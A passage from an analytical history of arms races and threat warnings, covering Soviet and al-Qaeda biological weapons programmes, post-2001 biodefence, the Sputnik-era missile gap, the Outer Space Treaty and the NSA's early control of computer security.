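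Unusually for an anti-weapons campaigner, Meselson argued from the national interest of the United States. The country already had nuclear weapons, and biological weapons were cheap, so if American scientists perfected them they would mainly help poorer countries that had no other way to threaten American cities. The administration gave some of the same reasons, and added that the weapons' effects were hard to predict or control. Nixon was blunter about deterrence, telling his speechwriter William Safire, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

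This supports Lewis-Jones's argument that states protect humanity when they see it as their own interest. Nixon's officials approved the policy because they thought the United States would be safer in a world without germ weapons, including its own, although Nixon also spoke of mankind when he announced it. It also helped that the country lost so little by giving them up. The Nixon Foundation says that the National Security Council "overwhelmingly agreed", which leaves out the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They wanted to keep some ability to retaliate, but did not fight for it as they would have for missiles.

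Nixon might have cut the programme even without scientists' warnings. Melvin Laird, his defense secretary, wanted a review, and protests over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, neither of which Nixon's renunciation covered, had made the White House keen to announce some restraint. The warnings probably mattered most in deciding how far he went. He could have shut down a few factories, or promised only not to use biological weapons first, as he did with chemical weapons. Meselson and his allies supplied the argument for giving up the whole category of biological weapons.

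The renunciation also cleared the way for a treaty. Britain had proposed in 1968 to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its opposition. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing and holding these weapons, which the Geneva Protocol had not done, but it allows work on defence and has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiators had learned from the atomic talks of 1946 how hard it was to agree on inspections, and they reached agreement on this treaty partly by leaving inspections out.

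### The Soviet programme

While its diplomats negotiated the Convention, the Soviet Union decided to rebuild its programme around the new techniques of genetic engineering. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, and describes a top-secret 1971 order that set up an organisation called Biopreparat. It looked like a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise but reported to the Ministry of Defence, which makes it a disguised case of military capture. At its peak the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest that any country has run. In 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax over part of the city and killed at least 68 people. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but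 Russia has since denied it again.

One explanation is that Moscow thought the Americans were cheating. *Are you really in a race?* lists the Soviet programme among mistaken races and calls it a response to an imaginary "bioweapons gap". Soviet scientists later told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg that the KGB had briefed all of them on an American offensive programme that their country had to match. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited buildings that the US Army was handing over for cancer research, and complained that the tour was superficial. The conversion had hardly started, so the buildings were still much as the army had left them.

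Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the KGB and of military intelligence, the GRU, had good enough reports to know that the American programme was over. He also thinks that the GRU regularly exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons, and that almost nobody outside it could contradict its claims. The Soviet programme was kept secret from Washington and from all but a few Soviet officials, so others in Moscow who might have doubted the justification for it never heard it.

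American intelligence may have made matters worse. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, describes how the United States used Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer spying for the Americans, to pass Moscow false reports that the American programme was continuing in secret. The purpose was presumably to make the Soviets waste money. Soviet leaders stepped up their own work in January 1973, at about the time the reports were arriving. Leitenberg and Zilinskas write in their history of the Soviet programme that false information of this sort "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax (quoted in Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012).

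If that is right, American officials helped a rival start an arms race by falsely telling it that one was under way. But the deception more likely enlarged a programme than created one, because the 1971 order came before the surge of 1973, and Zilinskas does not mention the deception among the six factors behind the decision that he lists in his 2016 paper. Garthoff's account also makes it harder to believe that the GRU's chiefs saw the truth clearly, because the secret intelligence they relied on would have included Polyakov's false reports.

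The ambitions of Soviet scientists and officers explain more of the original decision. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who became one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers, knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West and that catching up would take a lot of money. Former colleagues credited him with saying that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas says the line may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed regarded Ovchinnikov as the man who had persuaded the leadership.

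Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the programme, had heard from friends that Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971, modelled on one that a physicist had written to Stalin about nuclear weapons. Zilinskas dates the physicist's memorandum to 1938, which is probably too early, since nobody announced the splitting of uranium until January 1939. Pasechnik had not read Ovchinnikov's memorandum, but if his friends described it correctly, Ovchinnikov used a warning about atomic bombs as a template for requesting money for biological weapons.

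Ovchinnikov's ally in the army was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing germ warfare programme and had to defend it against colleagues who said that it produced few results and that a country with so many nuclear weapons did not need it. Nixon had just closed the American programme for much the same reason, which may have strengthened their case. Smirnov could answer that Nixon had lied and had secretly moved the work into universities and private companies. American publications helped him by accident. In 1970 the lead article in a US Army journal was a doctor's speculation about future biological weapons, and in the Soviet Union such an article would have meant that the government approved of the idea.

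The generals had reasons that did not depend on the Americans cheating. They worried about a war with China, whose troops had fought theirs on the border in 1969. They wanted any new technology that the West had. And if the United States really had given up biological weapons, it would be poorly prepared for a secret Soviet arsenal. The generals could therefore have made the same decision whether or not they believed in an American programme, so it is hard to say how much that belief mattered.

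The lack of inspection made the programme possible but does not explain why Soviet leaders wanted it. Zilinskas lists the good chance of keeping it secret as one of the six factors. Inspection might also have removed the programme's main excuse. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, toured the old American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991. He emigrated to the United States the following year and later wrote that he had come home from the tour convinced that there was no American weapons programme. But his superiors still wanted a report that found evidence of one, so some of them would have resisted the truth however many sites they inspected.

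There is a large gap in this evidence. The Soviet documents are still secret, and the scientists who talked to Leitenberg and Zilinskas were not senior enough to have seen the decision made. The account of what Smirnov and Ovchinnikov told the leadership is largely a careful reconstruction. From what is known, the Soviet Union would probably have modernised its programme in the 1970s even without false reports from Washington, because it had run one since 1928 and powerful people wanted to expand it, though the reports may have determined by how much.

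### The sugar bag and the memo

By the mid-1990s Americans had learned about the Soviet programme and another in Iraq. They also knew that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had tried for four years to make biological weapons and failed. Officials began to warn that terrorists would be next. In November 1997 William Cohen, the defense secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the people there.

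Seventeen months later, on 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote to Mohammed Atef, the military chief of al-Qaeda, about his reading on chemical and biological weapons. A reporter for the *Wall Street Journal* found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul after the Taliban fell. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes Zawahiri as writing that, despite the extreme danger of these weapons, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He added that the enemy had done this by repeatedly saying how easy the weapons were to make.

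This is the best evidence in any of these cases for an attention hazard, because Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to flatter American officials. The two men started a programme the next month with a budget of between $2,000 and $4,000.

The memo does not prove that Cohen gave them the idea. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests his broadcast as a possible trigger and mentions a report that a photograph of him with the sugar was found in Afghanistan, but Zawahiri named no one. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, thought that the Tokyo attack had first interested al-Qaeda in weapons of mass destruction. The group already had a committee for such weapons in the early 1990s, and in 1998 Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* adds that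 al-Qaeda's nuclear effort had stalled and that bin Laden talked of wanting a deterrent. Al-Qaeda was already looking for ways to kill very large numbers of people, and American warnings seem to have led it to give biological weapons a higher priority.

They did so, by Zawahiri's account, partly because officials said that the weapons were easy to make. They were not easy for al-Qaeda. It dismissed its first microbiologist in 2000 because Zawahiri was unhappy with his results, and replaced him with a man who had only a bachelor's degree. Then American forces arrived in late 2001. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) concludes that the group apparently never obtained the germs it wanted or got as far as laboratory work. It lacked expertise above all, which is one reason people now worry that AI could supply some. Officials could have told Congress how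 terrible an attack would be without also saying on television that it would be easy to carry out.

Governments depend less than terrorists on public information about biological weapons. In the early 1970s the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considered whether its large study of chemical and biological weapons might spread dangerous knowledge. It decided to publish because it judged that secrecy in this field mostly keeps the public ignorant, while governments find things out for themselves. The history of the big state programmes largely supports this view. The Soviet, French and Japanese armies all had germ warfare experts before the public heard much about the subject. Zawahiri had only books and the news, so he could learn more from public warnings. The argument for silence therefore has some force for small groups, though silence would also have left hospitals and voters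 uninformed.

### Biodefence after 2001

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. Americans had been warned of such an attack for years, but Congress provided far more money after it happened than it ever had in response to the warnings. Annual federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from roughly $400 million in 2001 to more than $7 billion in 2005. The foreword to Leitenberg's 2005 study puts the total over four years at almost $30 billion and criticises the government for having done virtually no analysis of the threat beforehand.

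The number of laboratories also grew. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 415 registered laboratories at the second-highest level of biological containment in 2004 and 1,495 in 2010. It also found that no single agency was responsible for knowing how many the country needed. Most of the money went to civilian health agencies, so the military had not taken over the work, but some of the work was secret. This included studies of possible future threats at a new Homeland Security laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the army base where the United States once developed its biological weapons.

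The FBI eventually concluded that the letters had come from Fort Detrick too. In August 2008 it named Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked for years on an anthrax vaccine. He had killed himself a few days earlier, as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial. Investigators thought he might have acted partly to rescue the vaccine programme, which was in trouble before the attacks and received new support after them. The FBI had earlier spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million.

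A committee of the National Academies reviewed the science in 2011 and found it weaker than the FBI had suggested. The genetic evidence was consistent with the anthrax having come from a flask in Ivins's charge, but the committee said the scientific evidence alone could not definitely show where it came from. The committee did not examine the rest of the case, including Ivins's late nights in the laboratory, and took no position on his guilt. If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack in American history came from inside the country's own biodefence programme. After the attack, the government gave many more people access to dangerous germs, although it also tightened the rules on who could work with them.

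Before anyone had named Ivins, Leitenberg warned that the letters were a poor guide to foreign terrorists as long as a link to American biodefence remained possible. Above all, he charged that officials and experts had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the danger for a decade. Government exercises gave imagined terrorists abilities far beyond those of any known group. Official estimates of the number of countries with offensive programmes had meanwhile fallen by between a quarter and a third from a peak of 13 in 2001. He compared the threat with malaria, tuberculosis and AIDS, which together killed about five million people a year, and influenza, which killed about 36,000 a year in the United States alone. The Carnegie Endowment (2006), a foreign policy think tank, called his study a "much-needed antidote".

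Bill Frist, the Republican leader in the Senate and a surgeon, was one of his main targets. In January 2005 Frist called biological attack the greatest existential threat in the world and said one was inevitable within ten years. Pearson's review of an earlier book by Leitenberg also quotes Frist's demand for a research effort that "even dwarfs the Manhattan Project". No attack close to the scale Frist feared happened in those ten years.

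People who defended the spending could reply that one quiet decade is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons was also real. Harmouch (2026) argues that evidence from Afghanistan refuted the idea that this interest was theoretical or exaggerated, and Harvard's Belfer Center has published an account of Zawahiri personally running an anthrax project aimed at mass casualties in the United States. An official American commission found in 2005 that the project had got further than intelligence analysts had believed. Preparations against an attack can also help in a natural epidemic. The government had paid to develop a safer smallpox vaccine because it feared terrorists, and doctors used the vaccine against mpox in 2022.

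Leitenberg is more convincing on how likely an attack was, but his opponents make the better case on whether to prepare for one. Vaccine stocks and disease surveillance are worth having even if no terrorist ever succeeds. Research that creates new dangers in order to study them is harder to justify, because it can alarm other governments and gives more people the chance to carry out an attack, as the FBI says Ivins did. Comparing death rates does not settle whether such research is justified. Even Anthony Fauci, who directed much of the civilian research and had often spoken about bioterrorism, said in February 2005 that an influenza pandemic was the greater threat.

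The expansion also made it harder for other governments to tell what the United States was doing. In July 2001, before the attacks, the Bush administration rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, saying inspections would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence and commercial secrets. Two months later the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been secretly copying parts of other countries' weapons work to learn how to defend against it. The projects may have been legal, since the Convention allows defensive research, but American officials would have been alarmed to find Russia doing the same. In 2012 Vladimir Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those that countries would develop in the more distant future. When his defence minister promised to work on the kinds of weapons Putin had described, some Russian commentators approved,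 saying the Americans were already building them.

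## Sputnik, the missile gap and the space race

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans believed the Soviets were building hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that could carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States in half an hour. In mid-1961 the Soviets had about four in service. This was another race based on a mistake, but the Americans discovered the mistake within four years because missile sites, unlike the inside of a germ laboratory, could be photographed by satellites. The two countries also directed part of their rivalry into civilian spaceflight, and in 1967 they agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

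Most of the people who raised this alarm wanted the United States to arm faster, so this is not an example of a plea for restraint backfiring. The case is still useful because it shows what a government did when it learned that its rival had hardly been racing.

### What Sputnik proved

Sputnik was a 184-pound aluminium sphere, slightly larger than a basketball, that sent out a radio beep. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) shows that its launch did not surprise the White House. Both countries had announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites for an international year of earth science, and by March 1957 American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets could launch one by the end of the year. The Army could have launched an American satellite sooner with its existing Redstone rocket. President Dwight Eisenhower's administration chose the Navy's Vanguard, which still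 needed two new stages, because it wanted the project to look scientific and not slow down work on missiles. Some officials had warned against coming second. Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's advisers, wrote in May 1955 that the prestige at stake made this "a race that we cannot afford to lose".

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent, and the Soviets had announced their first successful ICBM test that August. Their second satellite, launched on 3 November with a dog called Laika, weighed more than 1,100 pounds. But reaching orbit does not prove that a missile can hit a city, that its warhead will survive reentry, or that factories can mass-produce the missile. The Soviet rocket needed so much ground equipment that the Soviets deployed it at only one base, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection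 on the missile gap.

On 9 October a reporter pointed out that the Russians claimed both a satellite and an ICBM, and asked Eisenhower what he was going to do about it. Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that the two were "related only indirectly" and that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". Few reporters believed him, and he could not give one of his reasons for staying calm. The day before, Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, had told him that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States "a good turn". According to a NASA history, Sputnik had crossed many countries without protest from any of them, which set a precedent for the spy satellites that Eisenhower wanted.

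The physicist Edward Teller called Sputnik a worse defeat than Pearl Harbor. In November Senator Lyndon Johnson opened hearings on why the country had fallen behind, and on 6 December the first Vanguard rose a few feet and exploded in front of the press. The Army launched Explorer 1, the first American satellite, on 31 January 1958. Some historians now think there was more panic in newspapers and in Congress than among the public, but Congress controlled the money.

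### The Gaither report

Eisenhower also received a warning in secret. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that the National Security Council approved a study of fallout shelters in April 1957, six months before Sputnik. H. Rowan Gaither led the study panel until he fell ill. He was a lawyer who had helped found the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the air force. The panel soon decided that preventing a war would protect people better than shelters, and it delivered a much broader report on 7 November, four days after Laika's launch.

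The Security Resources Panel's *Report to the President* (1957) said that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to catch American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to strike back. The panel wanted to raise the planned first force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. Its most urgent proposals would cost $19 billion over five years, and air defences and shelters would cost another $25 billion, when the annual defence budget was $38 billion. If the government did not act at once, the panel wrote, "the risk, in our opinion, will be unacceptable".

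The same panel admitted that it had "too few solid facts" about what the Soviets could do. It also thought the United States might soon be in the best negotiating position it would ever have. Neither point got much attention when the *Washington Post* published the main findings in December. Minutes held by the rights group ICAAD show that Vice President Richard Nixon saw little harm in releasing the recommendations, because most of them were already in the paper. He was worried, however, about the panel's timetable of American weakness.

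Eisenhower sped up some missile and warning programmes but turned down most of the new spending, including the shelters. In securitization theory, he and Congress were separate audiences, and the panel persuaded Congress.

### Two agencies and an education law

Within a year of Sputnik, the US government set up two agencies. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began work inside the Defense Department in February 1958 with about $520 million. It ran military space projects at first, partly to stop the services from fighting over them, and later paid for the computer network that grew into the internet. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA in July. The agency opened on 1 October, taking over about 8,000 staff and an annual budget of roughly $100 million from an older civilian aeronautics agency.

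In September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which authorised about $1 billion, mostly over four years, for student loans, science equipment and language teaching. DocsTeach's *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* (1957) presents both laws as results of the new competition in technology, but some members of Congress had wanted federal money for education for years. A Senate staff member, Stewart McClure, later took credit for putting "defense" in the title to help the bill pass.

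Meanwhile the government started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union, by Bird and Bird's count.

### Counting missiles that did not exist

*Are you really in a race?* recounts that American analysts had made a similar mistake about bombers in the mid-1950s. They expected hundreds of Soviet long-range aircraft, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500, but the Soviets made only 93 of the model that caused most of the worry. In December 1957, the intelligence agencies judged in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* that the Soviet missile effort might be on a "crash" basis. They thought the Soviets could have 10 ICBMs by mid-1959 at the latest, 100 a year after that, and 500 two or three years after the first ten.

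They later cut these numbers, but not by enough. Bird and Bird reproduce a CIA comparison of the forecasts the agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air force forecast | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

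The air force's forecast for 1961, the year that mattered most in the missile gap argument, fell within the range that the other agencies accepted. Its forecasts for later years were the worst, and people often blame it for the missile gap.

There were already good reasons to doubt the forecasts. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts noted that the Soviets had made only 15 test flights since the previous November, rather than the 20 to 30 it had expected, and concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that building the forecast force would take up to half a million construction workers, but nobody could find them. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. The air force replied that the cameras had missed the others. Nobody could disprove this, because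 American U-2 spy planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union.

Officials also found it hard to correct the public estimate. In early 1959 Neil McElroy, the defense secretary, said the Soviets might soon lead by three to one. He thought American bombers made this no cause for panic, but Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* warned that the real gap could be much larger. A year later his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because analysts were now estimating what the Soviets would probably build rather than the most they could build. This was a better method, but it looked like a trick. Johnson demanded to know why the government had changed its "yardstick", and senators questioned Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, for most of a day.

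The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June treated this as fact. When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the important thing was "that Americans believed in our power", as quoted by Greg Thielmann in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

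### Were there really four?

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, joined RAND in the late 1950s because he thought he could help prevent a nuclear war. He worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there and did not join the pension plan, because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. He told The Real News Network that he and his colleagues thought of the Soviet leaders as "Hitler with nuclear weapons" and of Eisenhower as a doddering old man who played too much golf. The Army and Navy believed the Soviets had only a few ICBMs, and some of Ellsberg's Air Force colleagues called this view treasonous.

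Ellsberg says that in September 1961, while working at the Pentagon, he learned that new satellite photographs of every possible site showed only four Soviet ICBMs. He was not cleared to know this, and if he had told his friends at RAND, they could all have lost their access to secrets. As a result, some of the people most worried about the missile gap were among the last to learn that it did not exist.

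The declassified estimate is less exact than the figure of four. In the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), dated 21 September, analysts put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers but allowed that the true number might be only "a few". The air force dissented with a figure of about 50. The analysts thought they had good coverage of just over half of the most likely areas. *Are you really in a race?* attributes the figure of four to the previous estimate, from June, but the Office of the Historian's records put that estimate at 50 to 100. The American Prospect (1994) also reports that a 1961 estimate showed only four.

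Ellsberg's figure of four missiles turned out to be right, although nobody in Washington could have been sure of it in September 1961. By October 1963, analysts had concluded that the Soviets never deployed more than four launchers for their first ICBM (Office of the Historian, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, 1963). Ellsberg's four were all at Plesetsk, one of five confirmed or possible bases listed in the September estimate, so he may have heard a count for that base alone.

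The United States had far more ICBMs than the Soviet Union in 1961. Ellsberg puts the American force at about 40 that September. The American Prospect gives 185 for that autumn, which is too high for ICBMs alone, since the usual count for the end of the year is just under 60. The United States also had missiles on submarines and more than a thousand bombers that could reach the Soviet Union. Its first ICBM entered service in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one, so it was never behind in missiles that were ready to fire.

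### Who gained

The air force cited the missile gap when it asked for money. Ellsberg says it wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles, the new solid-fuelled ICBM. Its contractors would have built them, and each big missile programme brought jobs to congressional districts. But people with a financial interest did not always exaggerate the threat. The experts who concluded in 1959 that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" rather than rushed included men from Hughes Aircraft and other defence firms.

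Senator John F. Kennedy gained most directly. He had been warning of a gap since 1958, and a month before the 1960 election he said on television that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. U-2 spy plane flights had not settled how many missiles the Soviets had deployed, and the first successful spy satellite had flown only that August. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* therefore overstates the evidence when it says spy plane photographs had disproved the gap. It also says that Kennedy's opponent, Nixon, kept quiet about the photographs to protect the secret. The missile gap came up when Dulles briefed Kennedy during the campaign, as Day describes in *Of myths and missiles*, but Dulles recorded that he had referred Kennedy to the Pentagon for an answer.

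Once in office, Kennedy won two extra appropriations that raised the defence budget by more than 15 per cent. Preble (2004), in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, argues that Kennedy's administration sustained the myth of a gap to justify a build-up. That is a fair account of the months after February 1961, when Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, told reporters there was no gap and the White House contradicted him. It is less clear that Kennedy had been lying before the election. In 1963 he asked his national security adviser for a history of the episode, which suggests he was still trying to understand it.

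### Would the missiles have come anyway?

*Are you really in a race?* suggests that the alarm brought forward American ICBMs by about five years, but this is hard to believe because the programme was already far along. Eisenhower had made the Atlas missile a top national priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, and it entered service less than two years after the Gaither report.

The alarm probably had more effect on how many missiles the country built. Eisenhower's last plans already included several hundred Minutemen, and Kennedy's government settled on 1,000. Ellsberg recalls McNamara reasoning that 400 would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union, but that Congress would impeach him if he asked for fewer than 1,000. The government already knew that the missile gap was false when it settled on that number. Ellsberg also cites Raymond Garthoff, who took part in an official review of the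 new intelligence. The reviewers concluded that the planned American forces were large enough, but nobody asked whether they were too large.

So the programme could continue without the belief that had helped to start it, much as the Manhattan Project had continued after the German threat ended. The political scientist Charles Glaser uses the term suboptimal arming for a build-up that is "poorly matched to its security environment", as quoted in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, which Belfield co-wrote.

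Ellsberg argues that if the Soviets could have built hundreds of missiles and chose not to, they were not planning to conquer the world, and Khrushchev would probably have accepted a low limit on both sides. The first claim is persuasive, but the second is more doubtful, because analysts in September 1961 thought the Soviets had skipped a clumsy first missile to concentrate on a better one. The analysts predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the Soviets had 91. By October 1972 the Soviets had an estimated 1,527, according to an American intelligence document at The Black Vault. During the 1960s, American analysts had gone from overestimating Soviet forces to underestimating them. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* explains that they failed to see how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match American missiles.

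A race based on a mistake had become real, and the way Washington corrected the mistake may have contributed to that. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, said in a speech that the United States was well ahead. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin. Belfield, following Ellsberg, thinks Khrushchev took the speech as a deliberate humiliation and that the largest nuclear test in history, nine days later, was part of his reply. But Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke. The speech is more likely to have influenced his decision the next year to put missiles in Cuba, a cheap way to make up for the ICBMs he did not have.

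### The race to the Moon

Eisenhower did not want the armed services to control space. In 1959 he told his science adviser that he feared "squatters' rights", meaning that each service would start small projects and then claim the territory, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. He moved the Army's best rocket team, under Wernher von Braun, to NASA over the Army's objections. But the civilian and military programmes were never fully separate. According to another memorandum from the same office, he expected NASA to prove what large rockets could do so that the military could take over what it needed. The CIA and the air force ran the spy satellites in secret, but NASA's public programme was civilian, which kept most of the space race out of military control.

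Kennedy turned that programme into a race. In April 1961 the Soviets sent the first man into orbit, and a CIA-backed invasion of Cuba failed a few days later. In May Kennedy asked Congress to fund a Moon landing by the end of the decade. Spending on the Apollo project peaked at about 0.4 per cent of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project. This race too may have been mistaken at the start, because the Soviet leadership did not approve its own Moon landing programme until 1964. Apollo threatened no one, though it was very expensive and three astronauts died in a fire on the ground.

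The Moon race added to the arms race rather than replacing it. The United States paid for both Apollo and 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the same decade. Without Sputnik, it would still have launched satellites, which it had been planning to do since 1955, but Congress probably would not have paid for Apollo.

### Why nuclear weapons stayed out of orbit

In January 1967 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Outer Space Treaty. Its members promise not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. The treaty does not ban spy satellites or missiles that pass through space on the way to a target.

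The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little of military value by accepting the ban. A bomb in orbit spends most of its time far from its target. It costs more than a missile in a silo, is harder to aim and control, and would frighten the other side every time it passed overhead. The Soviets kept one related weapon, a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full orbit. American officials decided that testing it without a warhead did not break the treaty.

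Both countries also had satellites to protect. In July 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific, and the radiation damaged several satellites, including American and British ones. The Soviets began flying their own spy satellites that year and soon dropped their demand for a ban on them. Countries had grown used to satellites overhead, as Eisenhower had hoped in 1957.

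Each side could watch for cheating up to a point. Radar can track every large object in orbit, but it cannot show whether one contains a bomb, and the Outer Space Treaty provides for visits only to bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about this in 1967, but the government accepted the risk because a force large enough to matter would need many heavy satellites and a lot of testing, which would be difficult to hide. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also banned weapons that its American supporters thought they could do without, but a secret germ factory was much easier to conceal.

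These conditions can change. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to put in orbit and use against satellites. Russia denied it, then vetoed a United Nations resolution calling on countries not to develop such weapons. A bomb in orbit is still a poor way to attack a city, but it could be very effective against the thousands of satellites that armies now depend on.

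## Computer security: from a 1983 film to military cyber commands

Satellites could photograph missile sites, but nothing comparable shows what a country's hackers can do. Hackers need no factory or test range, and people who are good at protecting computers are usually good at breaking into them too. American officials therefore judged their rivals' abilities largely by their own country's. From 1983 onwards, warnings about computer security twice helped the military gain control of it. Congress reversed much of the first takeover within four years, but the second has lasted.

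### A film and a directive

On 4 June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager looking for new computer games breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Four days later, at a meeting about missiles, Reagan described the plot to members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think", according to *Dark Territory*, Kaplan's history of cyber war.

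Specialists had known this for years. In 1967 Willis Ware, who ran computer science at RAND, warned that anyone who got into one part of a shared network could reach the rest. The Pentagon was about to build such a network, and the project's chief scientist begged not to have to deal with security yet. Ware also told the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's codebreaking and eavesdropping agency, that only it had the expertise for this work. *American Cryptology*, the NSA's official history, records that many people there wanted to avoid it. The agency did not get a Computer Security Center until 1981. Meanwhile, two young screenwriters had asked Ware whether a hacker could really reach a military computer by telephone. He said yes, because officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left lines open. The screenwriters used this in *WarGames*, which brought Ware's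 warning to the president.

In September 1984 Reagan signed *National Security Decision Directive Number 145* (NSDD-145), which made the head of the NSA "National Manager" for the security of government computers, with authority to approve all standards and equipment. The rules covered classified information and also unclassified information whose loss might harm national security. An assistant secretary of defense would chair the committee that wrote them. Donald Latham, who held that post, had supplied Vessey's answer to Reagan and then drafted the directive.

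Latham and his colleagues had turned a story about a threat to humanity into a national security policy. In the film, the military has handed control of its missiles to a computer, and everyone on earth is at risk until the computer works out that nobody can win a nuclear war. The directive dealt mainly with foreign spies, and it protected information that mattered to the United States.

Reagan's question may not have mattered as much as Kaplan suggests. In September 1983 officials were already circulating an early draft of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). According to an attached note, a working group had first met on 29 August to rewrite a 1977 telecommunications policy, and the NSA had prepared the text. An NSA official later wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive, in a memo quoted on the privacy group EPIC's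 page *Computer Security Act of 1987*. The NSA's history attributes the directive to Soviet eavesdropping, a few determined White House staff and the exposure of the Walker spy ring. The spy ring's exposure cannot have been a cause, because the FBI arrested John Walker eight months after Reagan signed the directive.

Still, the film may have had some effect. The 1977 policy covered telecommunications, and the working group added computers to it less than three months after Reagan's question. According to the attached note, this changed the policy's scope significantly, and the NSA's new role was controversial. Reagan probably gave people who already wanted a larger NSA role a chance to move faster and ask for more. Without *WarGames*, a similar directive would probably have followed within a few years. The film's influence on criminal law is easier to see. Hack Curio's *Hacker Depictions*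 notes that legislators screened it while working on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

### Congress takes some of it back

Placing civilian computers under a military intelligence agency was a clear case of military capture, and Congress objected almost at once. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, complained that the NSA tended "to classify everything". Dan Glickman, a Kansas Democrat, pointed out that the White House could avoid public notice and congressional oversight by calling a regulation a national security directive.

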